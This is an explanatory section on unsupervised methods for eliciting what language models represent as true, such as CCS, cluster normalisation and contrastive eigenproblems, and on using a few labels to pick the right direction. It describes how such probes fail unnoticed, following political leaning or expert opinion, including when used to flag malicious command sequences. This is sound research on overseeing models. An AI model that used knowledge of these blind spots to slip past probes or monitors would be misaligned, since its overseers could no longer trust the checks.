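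Cluster normalisation helped a good deal in three of the four comparisons, but using labels still worked better. The method also needs each cluster to contain both kinds of answer. If every "Banana" review were positive and every "Shed" review negative, subtracting the cluster averages would remove the information about truth along with the information about the word. Normalisation made almost no difference when accuracy depended on how the researchers worded the instructions, because there was no separate group to remove.

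Cluster normalisation did less well in a later test, where it did not appreciably improve CCS or the principal component. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave a Llama model two solutions to each of many maths problems and added that a professor favoured one of the answers. Perhaps the professor's opinion did not form clusters that the method could find, because it was a different number in every problem.

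Canavan and colleagues also used political statements that people had labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the results of nearly all the methods that lacked labels for the task matched political leaning better than accuracy. Only combinations of many principal components avoided this.

### Several directions instead of one

If the activations support several good divisions, a method could report them all. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, replace the training of CCS with a calculation that finds the directions $v$ for which

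$$-\sum_i (v \cdot x_i^+)(v \cdot x_i^-)$$

is largest, where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the two activations of pair $i$ after the usual subtraction. The sum is large when the two versions lie far out on opposite sides. The calculation returns a whole series of directions at right angles to one another, each with its own value.

The COPA dataset contains questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS usually did little better than guessing on it. Schouten and Bloem found two prominent directions. The first separated pleasant from unpleasant events, such as gracious guests from hungry ones, and the second predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time. On statements about which country a city is in, using activations from the final full stop, the first principal component of the differences predicted the right answer 51 per cent of the time and the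 second 97 per cent. For comparisons of numbers, the fourth component was the useful one.

The values can therefore serve as a warning without any labels. When one value is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably differ in only one important way. When several are large, or they decline gradually, there is more than one candidate direction, and CCS tended to give different results from run to run. But the values can't identify which direction represents truth.

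### Choosing between the candidates

A few labels are often enough to identify the right direction. Suppose there are five candidate directions, one of them right 97 per cent of the time and the others no better than guessing. On 20 labelled statements, the good direction has a 99.7 per cent chance of getting at least 17 right. A useless one has only a 0.3 per cent chance of getting at least 17 right or at least 17 wrong. The same 20 labels also show which side means "true". A weaker direction needs more labels, since one that is right 70 per cent of the time, as on COPA, has only an 11 per cent chance of getting at least 17 right.

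Labels can also replace the search for candidates. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes a direction for correct answers from the average displacement over fifty labelled examples, without any training. Some categories cannot be found without labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the "better" poems were those that mentioned the sun. A method that looks for consistent labels without human help did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model singled out that preference.

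The labels have to fit the task, though. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to rank sequences of computer commands, with safe ones meant to score above malicious ones. With a large Llama model, it ranked a random pair correctly 87 per cent of the time. No method without labels exceeded 75 per cent when at least 99 per cent of its training examples were safe. With a smaller model the labelled probe was right only 67 per cent of the time, and on the political statements it followed political leaning, as most of the other methods did. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods where they have no answers to check against.

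A label helps to choose between candidates only if they classify the labelled example differently. Alice's opinions were random, so they differed from the reviewer's on about half of the reviews, and labels for those reviews could show whether a direction followed her or the reviewer. If she had always agreed with the reviewer, no number of labels would have separated the two. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps them predict text. On simple facts, a direction for "true" and one for "what experts believe" will give the same answers, so labels from experts will fit both. The two directions will give different answers where the experts are wrong, and the experts' labels would then favour the direction for what experts believe.
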